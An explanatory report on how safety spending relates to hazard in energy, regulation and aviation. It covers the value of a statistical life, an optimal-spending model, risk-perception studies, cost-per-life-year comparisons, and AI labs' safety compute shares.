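# Safety investment and hazard in aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and biosecurity, and what the record suggests for AI

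## What counts as safety investment and how it can be compared with hazard

Safety investment is the money, staff, time or computing power that people use to make accidents and misuse less likely or less harmful. Airlines invest in safety when they train pilots for engine failures, nuclear operators when they install backup cooling, drug companies when they run clinical trials, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) when they test a model before release. It is hard to tell whether more dangerous technologies get more safety investment, as one would expect, because once people have invested in controlling a danger, much of it is no longer visible.

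The word "danger" can refer to inherent hazard or residual risk. Inherent hazard is the harm a technology could do if nobody spent anything on making it safe. Residual risk is the expected harm (the size of each possible harm weighted by its probability) that remains after safety measures are in place. Accident statistics are a rough measure of residual risk but reveal little about inherent hazard, because a low accident rate is consistent with both a technology that has little inherent hazard and a very hazardous one that people spend heavily to make safe.

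Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* imagines a European town of 150,000 people, which uses about one terawatt-hour of electricity a year, and counts deaths from accidents and air pollution. Solar power would kill one person there every 50 years, nuclear power one every 33 years and wind one every 25 years, while coal would kill at least 25 people every year. The three low rates are so uncertain that they probably overlap. Yet a reactor core is more dangerous to leave unattended than a solar panel, which cannot melt down. The reactor has its low rate because of containment, backup cooling, operator training and inspection.

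Hydropower has caused 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour since 1965, almost all of them from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed about 171,000 people. Without Banqiao, the rate would be 0.04, the same as wind. A low death rate may therefore mean that the hazard is small, that safety spending is high, or that a rare disaster has not happened yet.

### Safety share, and the trouble with counting

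Researchers compare safety investment with hazard using three yardsticks: safety share, cost per life-year saved, and residual risk.

Safety share is safety investment as a fraction of a firm's or sector's total spending, research budget or computing power. It is easy to misread because it depends so much on which of these is the denominator. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions two well-known figures for AI. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of keeping superhuman AI aligned with human intentions. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of a fixed stock of computing power and the second is a share of a budget. A company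 whose stock kept growing could also honour the pledge while the safety share of its current computing power shrank. Safety share measures effort rather than results, so the same 5% may be more than one industry needs and dangerously little for another.

Safety investment, the numerator, is no easier to measure. Some safety spending has its own line in the accounts, such as inspectors' salaries or fire alarms, but much of it is part of a larger expense, as when the price of a nuclear plant includes a thicker pressure vessel. Simulator hours teach a pilot both to fly and to survive an emergency, and there is no generally accepted way to divide their cost between the two. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of accident law, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) defines care as expenditure "or the value of effort devoted to it". Some of that effort leaves no record, such as how often a driver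 checks the rear-view mirror, an example Shavell gives. People can also reduce harm by doing the dangerous thing less often, which Shavell treats separately from care. The sacrifice is then whatever benefit they gave up.

Delay is one such cost. A drug company that waits for trial results loses years of sales, but its accounts don't record the loss as a safety expense. Gan's model shows how the same thing could happen at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It starts with a developer that puts 50% of its computing power into building stronger models, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. Any increase in safety research has to come from the other two uses, which means either less service for customers now or a later arrival of stronger models. The developer's accounts would include the chips and electricity, but not the lost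 service or the delay. Gan measures both by the service customers give up. In the main scenario, the limit on that loss is 11.5% of what customers would have received over an 18-month period of rapid progress, or about 2.1 months of average service.

Safety investment is also hard to measure because the same work can make a model both safer and more capable, a problem that is sharper in AI than in most fields. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track, one of which is how computing power is allocated. The company's own figures depend heavily on how it classifies work that serves both purposes. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI* reported that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026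 went to safety, as did 12% of the part used for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Counting that work as safety would have raised the safety share.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any perfect classification. They prefer to err in the same direction as Anthropic, because they want to limit capability work and a company could otherwise relabel it as safety work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would instead require a company to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety computing, so that it gained little by hiding capability work there. That might keep companies honest, but it would not produce a figure that could be compared with an airline's maintenance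 budget.

### Cost per life-year and the value of a statistical life

Cost per life-year saved, unlike safety share, takes results into account. It is the net cost of a safety measure divided by the years of life it saves. Suppose a road barrier programme costs $50 million, avoids $10 million in repairs and hospital bills, and prevents ten deaths among people who would have lived another 40 years on average. The net cost is $40 million for 400 years of life, or $100,000 per life-year.

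To judge whether $100,000 is good value, a government needs to put a price on safety. It usually uses the value of a statistical life, the sum officials use to price small reductions in the risk of death. In US policy this is about $10 million per expected death avoided, though that round figure is somewhat out of date. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives, in its current table, $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. The increase reflects growth in prices and real incomes.

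The value of a statistical life is the amount a group would pay for small reductions in risk, divided by the number of lives those reductions would save on average. It is not a price on any particular person. Acton, in *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, takes a programme that lowers the chance of death by one in ten thousand for each of 100,000 people. On average it saves ten lives, and nobody can say whose. If each person would pay $1,000 for that reduction, the group would pay $100 million, or $10 million per life saved. The estimates draw on choices people already make. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* notes that concern about injury and death affects which jobs people take and which products they buy.

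When Acton wrote in the 1970s, most evaluations instead valued a life at the person's future earnings. Acton objected that this treats people like machines, worth whatever they produce. Under that method, a programme that extended the lives of fatally ill children would be worth nothing, and saving a white man in his fifties would be worth more than saving a white woman in her twenties. Willingness to pay avoids those results, but Acton notes that it also depends partly on people's finances.

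A single average also leaves out age and the manner of death. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double the adult figure for children, but the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that its approach had no sound rationale (Federal Register, 2026). People seem to fear a plane crash more than a car crash, and may want more spent on preventing it even where the chance of dying is smaller. The figure also does not apply to an identified victim, such as a miner trapped underground, whom societies will usually try to rescue at almost any price. It measures what people would pay to lower risks, and *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety* warns against confusing it with the cost of a very cheap way of saving lives, such as the roughly $5,000 per life saved by donating through GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

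Governments have never consistently applied one value to a life. Acton cites a study in which the value implied by public decisions ranged from a few thousand dollars in highway design to over a million for a bomber's ejection system. Later surveys of cost per life-year also found wide variation. Some of it may reflect real differences in what people fear, but Acton attributed much of it to scattered decision-making, special interests and ignorance. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its air pollution rules. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, the agency's reason was that the dollar figures conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The agency will still estimate emissions cuts and will still count industry's costs in dollars, but it can no longer combine health benefits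 and costs in a single total.

Cost per life-year has a more basic weakness for technologies whose disasters are rare, because researchers have to estimate the deaths avoided with a model. They can count deaths on a road before and after a barrier is installed, but they have no such count for the deaths a reactor's containment building prevents. The cost per life-year is therefore only as reliable as the model's estimate of the inherent hazard.

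### A basic model of how much to spend

Economists have a standard way of thinking about the right amount of safety spending, which Shavell traces to work by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner in the early 1970s. Society bears two costs, the money it spends on care and the expected harm from the accidents that still happen, and it should minimise the total. A simple version is to choose yearly spending *s* to minimise

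s + p₀ · L · exp(−ks)

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of an accident with no safety spending, L is the loss if one happens, and k is the effectiveness of spending. The product p₀L is the inherent hazard in dollars per year, and the second term is the residual risk. The exponential curve implies diminishing returns, because each additional dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk and therefore a smaller amount than the dollar before it.

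One more dollar prevents k times the remaining expected loss, and spending should stop where that equals exactly one dollar. Solving for that point gives

s\* = ln(k · p₀ · L) / k

provided k·p₀·L is greater than 1. If it is 1 or less, even the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of harm and the best amount is zero.

Suppose a technology has a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost $10 billion (about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, ignoring property damage). Its inherent hazard is $100 million a year. If k is 1 per $20 million, every $20 million of spending cuts the remaining risk by about 63%.

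| Yearly spending | Yearly chance of accident | Expected loss remaining | Total cost | Harm prevented by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $100 million | $100 million | $5.00 |
| $20 million | 0.37% | $37 million | $57 million | $1.84 |
| $32 million | 0.2% | $20 million | $52 million | $1.00 |
| $60 million | 0.05% | $5 million | $65 million | $0.25 |

The best amount is about $32 million. Anything below it is under-investment, meaning that another dollar spent on safety would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm to society. At $60 million the technology is safer, but the last dollars reduce expected harm very little. A company that could never pay for the whole loss would use a smaller L in the formula and spend less.

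If the loss is instead $100 billion, with everything else the same, the hazard is ten times as large, but the best amount to spend rises to only about $78 million, less than two and a half times as much. The remaining expected loss is again $20 million, because the stopping rule depends only on k. For a loss this large, that means cutting the yearly chance of an accident to 0.02%, or one in 5,000 years, compared with one in 500 for the milder technology. So if both industries spend the best amount, the more hazardous one has fewer accidents.

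The accident record would take a long time to show any of this. The milder technology, with a 0.2% chance of an accident each year, has about a 90% chance of going fifty years without one. With no safety spending at all, that chance would still be about 60%. Fifty years without an accident is therefore weak evidence that anyone spent the right amount on safety, or spent anything on it.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied a model of the same type to computer security. They found that, for two broad classes of curve, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect with no extra protection. The exponential curve has the same limit, and the two examples above fall below it, at 32% and 8%. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that later work extended the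 result to every curve on which each further dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one.

The ceiling still depends on assumed curves relating spending to risk, which real safeguards need not follow. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) acknowledge in *Investing in Cybersecurity* that the ceiling fails in some cases. For example, a safeguard that costs $90 million a year, does nothing until it is complete and then removes a $100 million expected loss is worth buying, even though its cost is 90% of the hazard.

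The less-than-proportional rise in spending also depends on how risk falls with spending. If risk falls as 1/(1 + ks), which has a longer tail than the exponential, the best amounts in the two examples are about $25 million and $121 million, nearly a fivefold increase. If the more hazardous technology is also ten times as hard to make safe, the exponential model gives $322 million, exactly ten times the original figure. Gordon and Loeb found that for some curves the best amount first rises with vulnerability and then falls, because protecting a system open to almost any attack may cost more than it is worth.

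A more serious limit is that Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophes, reasoning that a decision-maker who faces one will not care only about averages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless applies their ceiling to overseeing AI agents, advising organisations to spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on human review, automatic cut-offs and similar controls. That advice may be sensible for an agent that could issue wrong refunds, but it is no guide for an AI system whose failure could kill very large numbers of people, where p₀, L and k are all in dispute.

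Regulators who cannot calculate s\* often use a graded requirement instead, under which the amount of safety work required increases with the possible harm. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models exceed a threshold of training compute.

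## Studies that compare safety spending with risk across technologies

When nobody can calculate the right amount of safety, one can instead look at how much risk people have put up with in the past. Chauncey Starr, an engineer and dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried this in a 1969 article in *Science*. Starr supposed that society finds a roughly optimal balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. If so, accident records show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

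### Acceptable risk from accident records

Starr had two sets of data. One compared miners' hourly wages with their accident rates. The other was a chart of voluntary activities, such as skiing, and involuntary ones, such as exposure to natural hazards. Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure and benefit per person per year. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* explains these units.

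In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) quote the three results that made Starr's article famous. The risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They also seem to use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for judging other risks. Starr attached caveats to these results, but Otway and Cohen worried that readers had begun to treat the numbers as laws of behaviour, so they refitted the curves to the same data.

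Only a small part of a miner's wage can be compensation for danger, because most of it is payment for work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour, the average pay for basic work in soft-coal mining in 1967, the relationship between danger and the remaining pay was close to a straight line rather than a cube. Larger coal mines also tended to pay better than small ones while having fewer accidents, the opposite of what we would expect if higher wages compensate for higher risk.

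For the voluntary activities on Starr's chart, the best fit was risk proportional to benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed them arbitrarily along the benefit axis. The other three points alone gave an exponent of about 6. The two refitted curves cross, so there is no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk.

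Otway and Cohen did not offer 1.8 and 6 as better exponents. There were so few data points that changing any one of them changed the fitted curve, and a different method of estimating benefit could easily change a point. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the output of the utilities. Under a cube law, a tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, which is as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

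Otway and Cohen also raised objections that better data would not fix. Accident records show actual risks, but people act on their beliefs about risk, which are often poorly informed, and nobody recorded those beliefs. Attitudes may also change as technology changes society. And people take up activities for reasons that have little to do with safety. Starr had noticed that car travel spread as it became safer, but Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable income grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so more people could afford cars.

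Starr's method also cannot be used to test whether safety spending matches danger, because it assumes that the balance is already about right. In addition, it relies on accident rates, which measure residual risk and reveal little about how much anyone spent to keep them low.

### Dread and demand for regulation

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues also doubted Starr's assumptions, and in 1978 they surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, in Oregon about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber, who repeated the procedure 35 years later, describe it in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). Some participants rated each item's risk of death and others its benefit to society, giving the lowest item a 10 and scaling the rest against it. Everyone then judged whether each item's present level of risk was acceptable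 or, if it should change, how many times safer the item should be or riskier it could be.

Finally, participants scored each risk on nine seven-point scales. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can avoid harm through skill, how well scientists understand the risk, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether it provokes gut-level fear.

About half of the judgments in 1978 were that an activity should be safer. Participants accepted somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups, which gave some support to Starr's general idea. Voluntariness was only one of several things that mattered.

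The nine scores tended to rise and fall together. The researchers reduced them to two dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many correlated measurements. In the group's later work, a risk scores high on "dread" if people find it frightening, uncontrollable, catastrophic and likely to kill, and think its harms and benefits are unfairly distributed. It scores high on "unknown" if the harm is new, delayed, hard to observe and poorly understood.

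Dread is the dimension that matters most for safety policy. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier lay people thought it, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. Lay people could estimate yearly deaths reasonably well when asked, but their risk ratings did not follow those estimates. Experts' ratings closely followed yearly deaths.

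According to the teaching notes *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, League members expected nuclear power to kill about 20 people in an average year. The technical estimate was 100, and the members' own estimate for swimming was 930. Yet they placed nuclear power among the riskiest of the 30 items. Slovic and colleagues suggested that an accident's effect on society depends partly on what people think it reveals about future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths but did great damage to the nuclear industry, damage that a formula using only the number of deaths would not have predicted.

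Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans online in 2013 and got partly similar results. Participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as in 1978 (a rank correlation of 0.83), and two dimensions similar to the original ones accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scores. Participants still judged risks that scored higher on dread to be greater, but they judged those that scored higher on "unknown" to be, if anything, smaller.

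In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought greater, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 between perceived risk and demand for safety. This link did not reappear in 2013, when the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, neither statistically significant. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but considered that level of risk about acceptable. Commercial aviation ranked second on dread, but on average participants thought it could acceptably be slightly riskier.

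The samples were small and came from different populations, so the change may not be real. People can also dread plane crashes and still be satisfied with how well airlines prevent them, which would explain the aviation result. Participants were judging present risk, with existing safety spending in place, so their answers don't show how much they would want to spend on the same hazard if nobody had controlled it yet.

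Other critics thought questionnaires were the wrong tool. Douglas and Wildavsky argued in 1982 that questionnaires leave out the social processes that lead a society to fear some risks and overlook others. Otway and Thomas suspected that arguments about risk were really about who has the right to decide and who has to live with the hazard.

### The cost of saving a year of life

Starr and the psychologists had no figures for safety spending. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs, John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis and several co-authors, came closer to providing them. The team collected published economic analyses of 587 measures relevant to the United States, including vaccinations, advice to stop smoking, aircraft safety and controls on benzene. The original analysts had used different methods, so the team set common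 definitions, revised the published estimates to fit where it could, and expressed each result as net cost per life-year saved.

The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. Regulators differed even more, with a median of about $23,000 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and $7.6 million for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

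If avoiding a death is worth $10 million and each person saved lives another 40 years, a life-year is worth about $250,000. The FAA's median cost per life-year saved is less than a tenth of that, and the EPA's is about 30 times as much. Adjusting for inflation since 1995 does not change the comparison much. Americans appear to have been spending too little on aviation safety, if other measures that cheap were still available, and far too much on pollution control.

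The economist John Morrall had found a similar split in the 1980s. His table, *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, ranks 44 federal rules and proposals, in 1984 dollars. Safer steering columns in cars cost $100,000 per life saved, while a limit on formaldehyde in workplaces would have cost $72 billion. Most of the cheap entries concern accidents, and most of the expensive ones concern substances that cause cancer.

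Morrall also gave the yearly risk of death before each rule, which makes it possible to compare measures against risks of about the same size:

| Measure | Agency and status | Yearly risk before the rule | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas well servicing | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), proposed | 1.1 in 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Arsenic in workplaces | OSHA, adopted | 1.8 in 1,000 | $92.5 million |
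| Car steering columns | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, adopted | 7.7 in 100,000 | $100,000 |
| Asbestos in workplaces (1986) | OSHA, adopted | 6.7 in 100,000 | $89.3 million |
| Emergency floor lighting in aircraft | FAA, adopted | 2.2 in 100 million | $700,000 |
| Land disposal of waste | EPA, proposed | 2.3 in 100 million | $3.5 billion |

In each pair the risks are similar, but one measure costs at least several hundred times as much per life saved as the other. The size of the risk therefore explains very little of the cost. How easy the harm is to prevent explains the cost better, and corresponds to k, the effectiveness of spending, in the basic model of how much to spend.

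### Measures that nobody adopted

The second column of the table is as important as the last, because the 11 most expensive entries in Morrall's full list are all rules that agencies had only proposed or had rejected. Morrall listed two versions of a rule for acrylonitrile, an industrial chemical. OSHA adopted the one that cost $37.6 million per life saved and rejected the one that cost $308 million. An extreme figure for a rejected rule is evidence that regulators sometimes decline to spend the money.

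The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made this objection to Tengs and Graham in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002). She noted that no agency had ever implemented any of the nine toxin controls among the ten most expensive measures in the 1995 study. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per life-year, had never been an official proposal.

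Heinzerling mainly criticized a follow-up study in which Tengs and Graham examined the effect of moving the country's spending on 185 measures with national data to the most cost-effective ones. They calculated that the country could save about 60,200 more lives a year at the same cost, or as many lives as it already saved for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the waste "statistical murder", and the 60,000 figure became famous in debates about regulation.

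Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the EPA had implemented only 11 of them. Heinzerling took the record of what the EPA had adopted largely from a 1994 World Bank paper by George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper, *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* The agency had rejected or never proposed most of the other 79 measures, often because it thought the costs exceeded the benefits. Thirty-one of the 90 were bans on asbestos products. The EPA never banned ten of those products, and a court overturned its bans on the other 21. But most of the toxin controls that Tengs and Graham found cost-effective were already in force.

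This matters because only money that is being spent can be reallocated. Tengs replied that the follow-up study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. Experts the team had interviewed, she added, said that controls the EPA never issued might still have been partly in use. By Heinzerling's count, the study therefore treated at least 59 environmental measures as partly in place though no rule required them. Heinzerling thought it very unlikely that companies would voluntarily adopt controls that cost millions of dollars per life-year and mostly benefit other people. Some firms may have done so, but Tengs and Graham did not publish their implementation figures, so readers could not check how much of the possible saving was real.

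Heinzerling also found that some measures appeared several times, with estimates from different analysts. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appeared five times. In the 1995 study, controlling arsenic from glass plants cost either $2.3 million or $51 million per life-year, depending on the analyst, a 22-fold difference for the same hazard. A median of such estimates is bound to be rough.

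Other objections concerned what the studies counted. Tengs and Graham left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which are much of the reason for controlling pollution. They also discounted future life-saving benefits by 5% for each year of delay, so a death prevented 30 years from now counted for less than a quarter of a death prevented today. Cancer usually appears long after exposure, so discounting makes toxin controls look worse. Tengs defended discounting with a well-known paradox. If future lives count in full while money earns interest, it is always better to leave the money in the bank and save more lives later, so nobody ever saves any. Heinzerling answered that the cost of saving lives may rise in the meantime, that nobody can go back and prevent today's pollution, and that no real official keeps putting off saving lives in this way.

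Discounting cannot explain the whole gap, however. A 30-year delay at 5% multiplies the cost per life-year by a little more than four, while the median for toxin control was 58 times the median for injury prevention. Some of the remaining gap arises because cancer tends to affect older people, who have fewer years left to save.

More than half of the 60,000 lives came from changes in medicine, such as more advice to stop smoking. Toxin control contributed about 5%, and less than 2% came from moving money within the EPA's programmes. Tengs agreed that the studies did not assess regulators and called it a misrepresentation to say that they did. Heinzerling pointed out that Graham had used the figure before Congress to argue for changing federal regulation.

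Graham later ran the regulatory review office within the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health* compares ten rules from 1995 to 2000. The safety rules again tended to cost less per life-year than the health rules, but the range was much narrower than in the 1995 study. Two rules saved more money than they cost, protection against head injuries in cars cost about $50,000 per life-year, and a workplace limit on the solvent methylene chloride cost $1.16 million.

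The exception was a rule on by-products of disinfecting drinking water. It might have saved more than 5,000 life-years a year or none, so its estimated cost per life-year ranged from less than zero to infinity. OMB could include only rules with enough data, so the ten are not a fair sample, but they suggest that the rules agencies issue look considerably less wasteful than the ones they consider.

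### Whether spending follows hazard

Cost per life saved still varies widely when only adopted measures are counted. Of the 26 final rules Morrall listed, the most expensive was a ban on the hormone DES in cattle feed, at $132 million per life saved. That was over a thousand times the figure for the cheapest rule.

Across those 26 rules, agencies also tended to pay more per life saved when each exposed person was in greater danger, even if few people were exposed. None of the 14 rules that cost less than $5 million per life saved dealt with a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, but nine of the 12 costlier rules did. One rule on arsenic from copper smelters would save 0.06 lives a year at $26.5 million per life, but the people it protected faced a yearly risk of 9 in 10,000. The FAA's cabin fire rule saved 15 lives a year at $200,000 per life, among passengers whose individual risk was thousands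 of times smaller.

Whether spending follows hazard therefore depends partly on whether hazard means the danger to each exposed person or the total number of deaths. Paying more for the smelter rule makes sense if regulators want to protect the people in most danger, but not if they want to save as many lives as possible. The pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only 26 rules and the laws behind them gave agencies different instructions.

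Economists disagree in a similar way about disasters. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, imagines a group of 1,000 people facing one of three risks. In the first, each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year. In the second, there is a 1 in 10 chance that everyone faces a 1 in 100 risk of dying. In the third, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies. The expected number of deaths is one in every case, and each person's chance of dying is the same, so people who cared only about their own survival would pay the same amount to remove any of the three.

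Many people would pay more to prevent a disaster than to prevent the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Zeckhauser and Viscusi consider this irrational and want governments simply to save as many lives as they can. Freeman and Portney reply that people may sensibly care about more than the odds. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks people have two different concerns. One is a dislike of large death tolls, which can seem to imply that a life is worth more if it is lost alongside others. The other is a dislike of sharing a common fate that nobody in the group can influence, which is easier to defend ethically and is close to what Slovic and colleagues measured as dread. If this second concern is legitimate, some of the extra money spent on dreaded technologies buys something people value, but it will appear as waste in a comparison of costs per life-year.

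The comparative studies also cover rare disasters less well than any other hazard. None of Morrall's 44 entries concerns a reactor meltdown or a pandemic. Starr's method would miss most rare disasters too, because decades of accident records may not contain one.

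## Aviation: spending driven by visible crashes

Airline crashes are rare too, but they are public, and there have been enough of them to trace much of aviation's safety spending to particular accidents. Usually, after a crash, investigators who work for neither the airline nor its regulator find the cause, the regulator orders a new procedure or piece of equipment, and every airline pays for it.

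### From crash to rule

On June 30, 1956, a TWA Super Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. No controller was responsible for keeping planes apart in that airspace, so the crews had to watch for each other through the windows, known as "see and avoid". The Civil Aeronautics Board, which investigated accidents at the time, concluded in 1957 that the pilots had not seen each other in time. It could not establish why, but one possible reason it listed was that air traffic control lacked the staff and equipment to warn pilots about other traffic.

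Congress held hearings and funded radar and controllers. After two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between airliners and military jets, it passed the Federal Aviation Act. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1967, and gave it authority over airspace for both civil and military aircraft. The Civil Aeronautics Board continued to investigate accidents until 1967, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over. The separation matters because the FAA runs air traffic control, and if it investigated collisions, it would often have to find fault with its own work.

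Taxpayers bought the radar, and since 1970 taxes on tickets and fuel have covered a large part of the system, so nearly every passenger contributes. Airlines buy the safety equipment on board their own planes. In 1986 an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then required collision-warning devices on all large airliners, so no airline could undercut its rivals by leaving them out.

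Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, calls crashes a heavy price to pay for learning. The industry has also tried to learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report such events.

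Since 1997, airlines, unions and government agencies have also pooled their data in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, whose members agreed not to compete on safety. Analysts use flight recorder data from ordinary flights to spot problems such as a runway where planes increasingly come in too fast. Higgins would like AI companies to copy the arrangement, and puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million.

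### Matching effort to the worst outcome

Regulators learn from crashes what to fix in planes already flying. For new designs, the FAA and its European counterpart require manufacturers to make a failure less likely the more severe its possible result. Under DO-178C, an industry standard, the same severity ratings determine how much work goes into software.

| Worst result of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour | Software level | Objectives the developer must meet |
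|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion target from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that. They assumed a plane has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which limits each to one per billion flight hours.

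Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so manufacturers rely on calculation and redundancy instead. If two independent systems each fail about once every 32,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in a billion. This calculation no longer holds if the same cause can disable both systems. The rules therefore also require that no single failure, however unlikely, be able to cause a catastrophe.

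Software does not wear out, so it has no failure rate to multiply in this way. DO-178C instead prescribes how thoroughly developers must look for errors. At level A, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, so a decision with four conditions needs at least five tests. Level C requires only that the tests run every line. Level A also requires independent checking for 30 of its 71 objectives, compared with 18 of 69 at level B.

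Manufacturers do not publish how much level A adds to the cost of software. Consultants estimate that meeting the standard adds anywhere from a few tens of percent to more than 100 percent to the cost of ordinary development, a range too wide to rely on. Judging by the number of objectives, the largest increase in work comes between levels D and C, and moving from B to A mostly means more testing and more independent checks. The severity rating, which the manufacturer proposes, therefore determines much of the spending.

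### Death risk and spending over time

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured passengers' risk of death per boarding on commercial flights worldwide. Fortune (2025) and MIT News give their results:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
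| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade, and by 2018–2022 it was about 39 times lower than in the first period. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied accidents of all kinds at large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. In one of the paper's models, the accident rate falls by about 7% a year, which also halves it in ten years.

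One or two crashes can change a year's risk of death severalfold, so only averages over many years are a useful measure of safety. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 72 deaths on board in 2023 and 244 in 2024. With between four and five billion passengers a year, the risk per passenger was about 1 in 60 million in 2023 and 1 in 20 million in 2024. In 2025, the collision over Washington and an Air India crash in Ahmedabad killed 305 people aboard airliners, which puts that year's risk at 1 in 16 million or worse.

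There is no comparable series for safety spending. Rose wanted to relate accidents directly to airlines' safety investment, but adequate data on maintenance, staff quality and equipment did not exist. The closest long-run public figure is the FAA's budget. It was roughly $10 billion in 2000, $16 billion in 2010 and $17.6 billion in 2020. AAAE's *Airport Alert* gives $22.2 billion for 2026, slightly more than the $22.0 billion requested in FAA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Submission* (2025). After inflation, the 2026 budget is a little higher than in 2000 and somewhat lower than in 2010. The death risk fell by about 80% between 1998–2007 and 2018–2022.

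The budget may still matter, because it is hard to compare with the risk figures. Much of it pays for air traffic control, which keeps flights punctual as well as safe, and it excludes what airlines and manufacturers spend. The budget is also American, while the risk figures cover the whole world.

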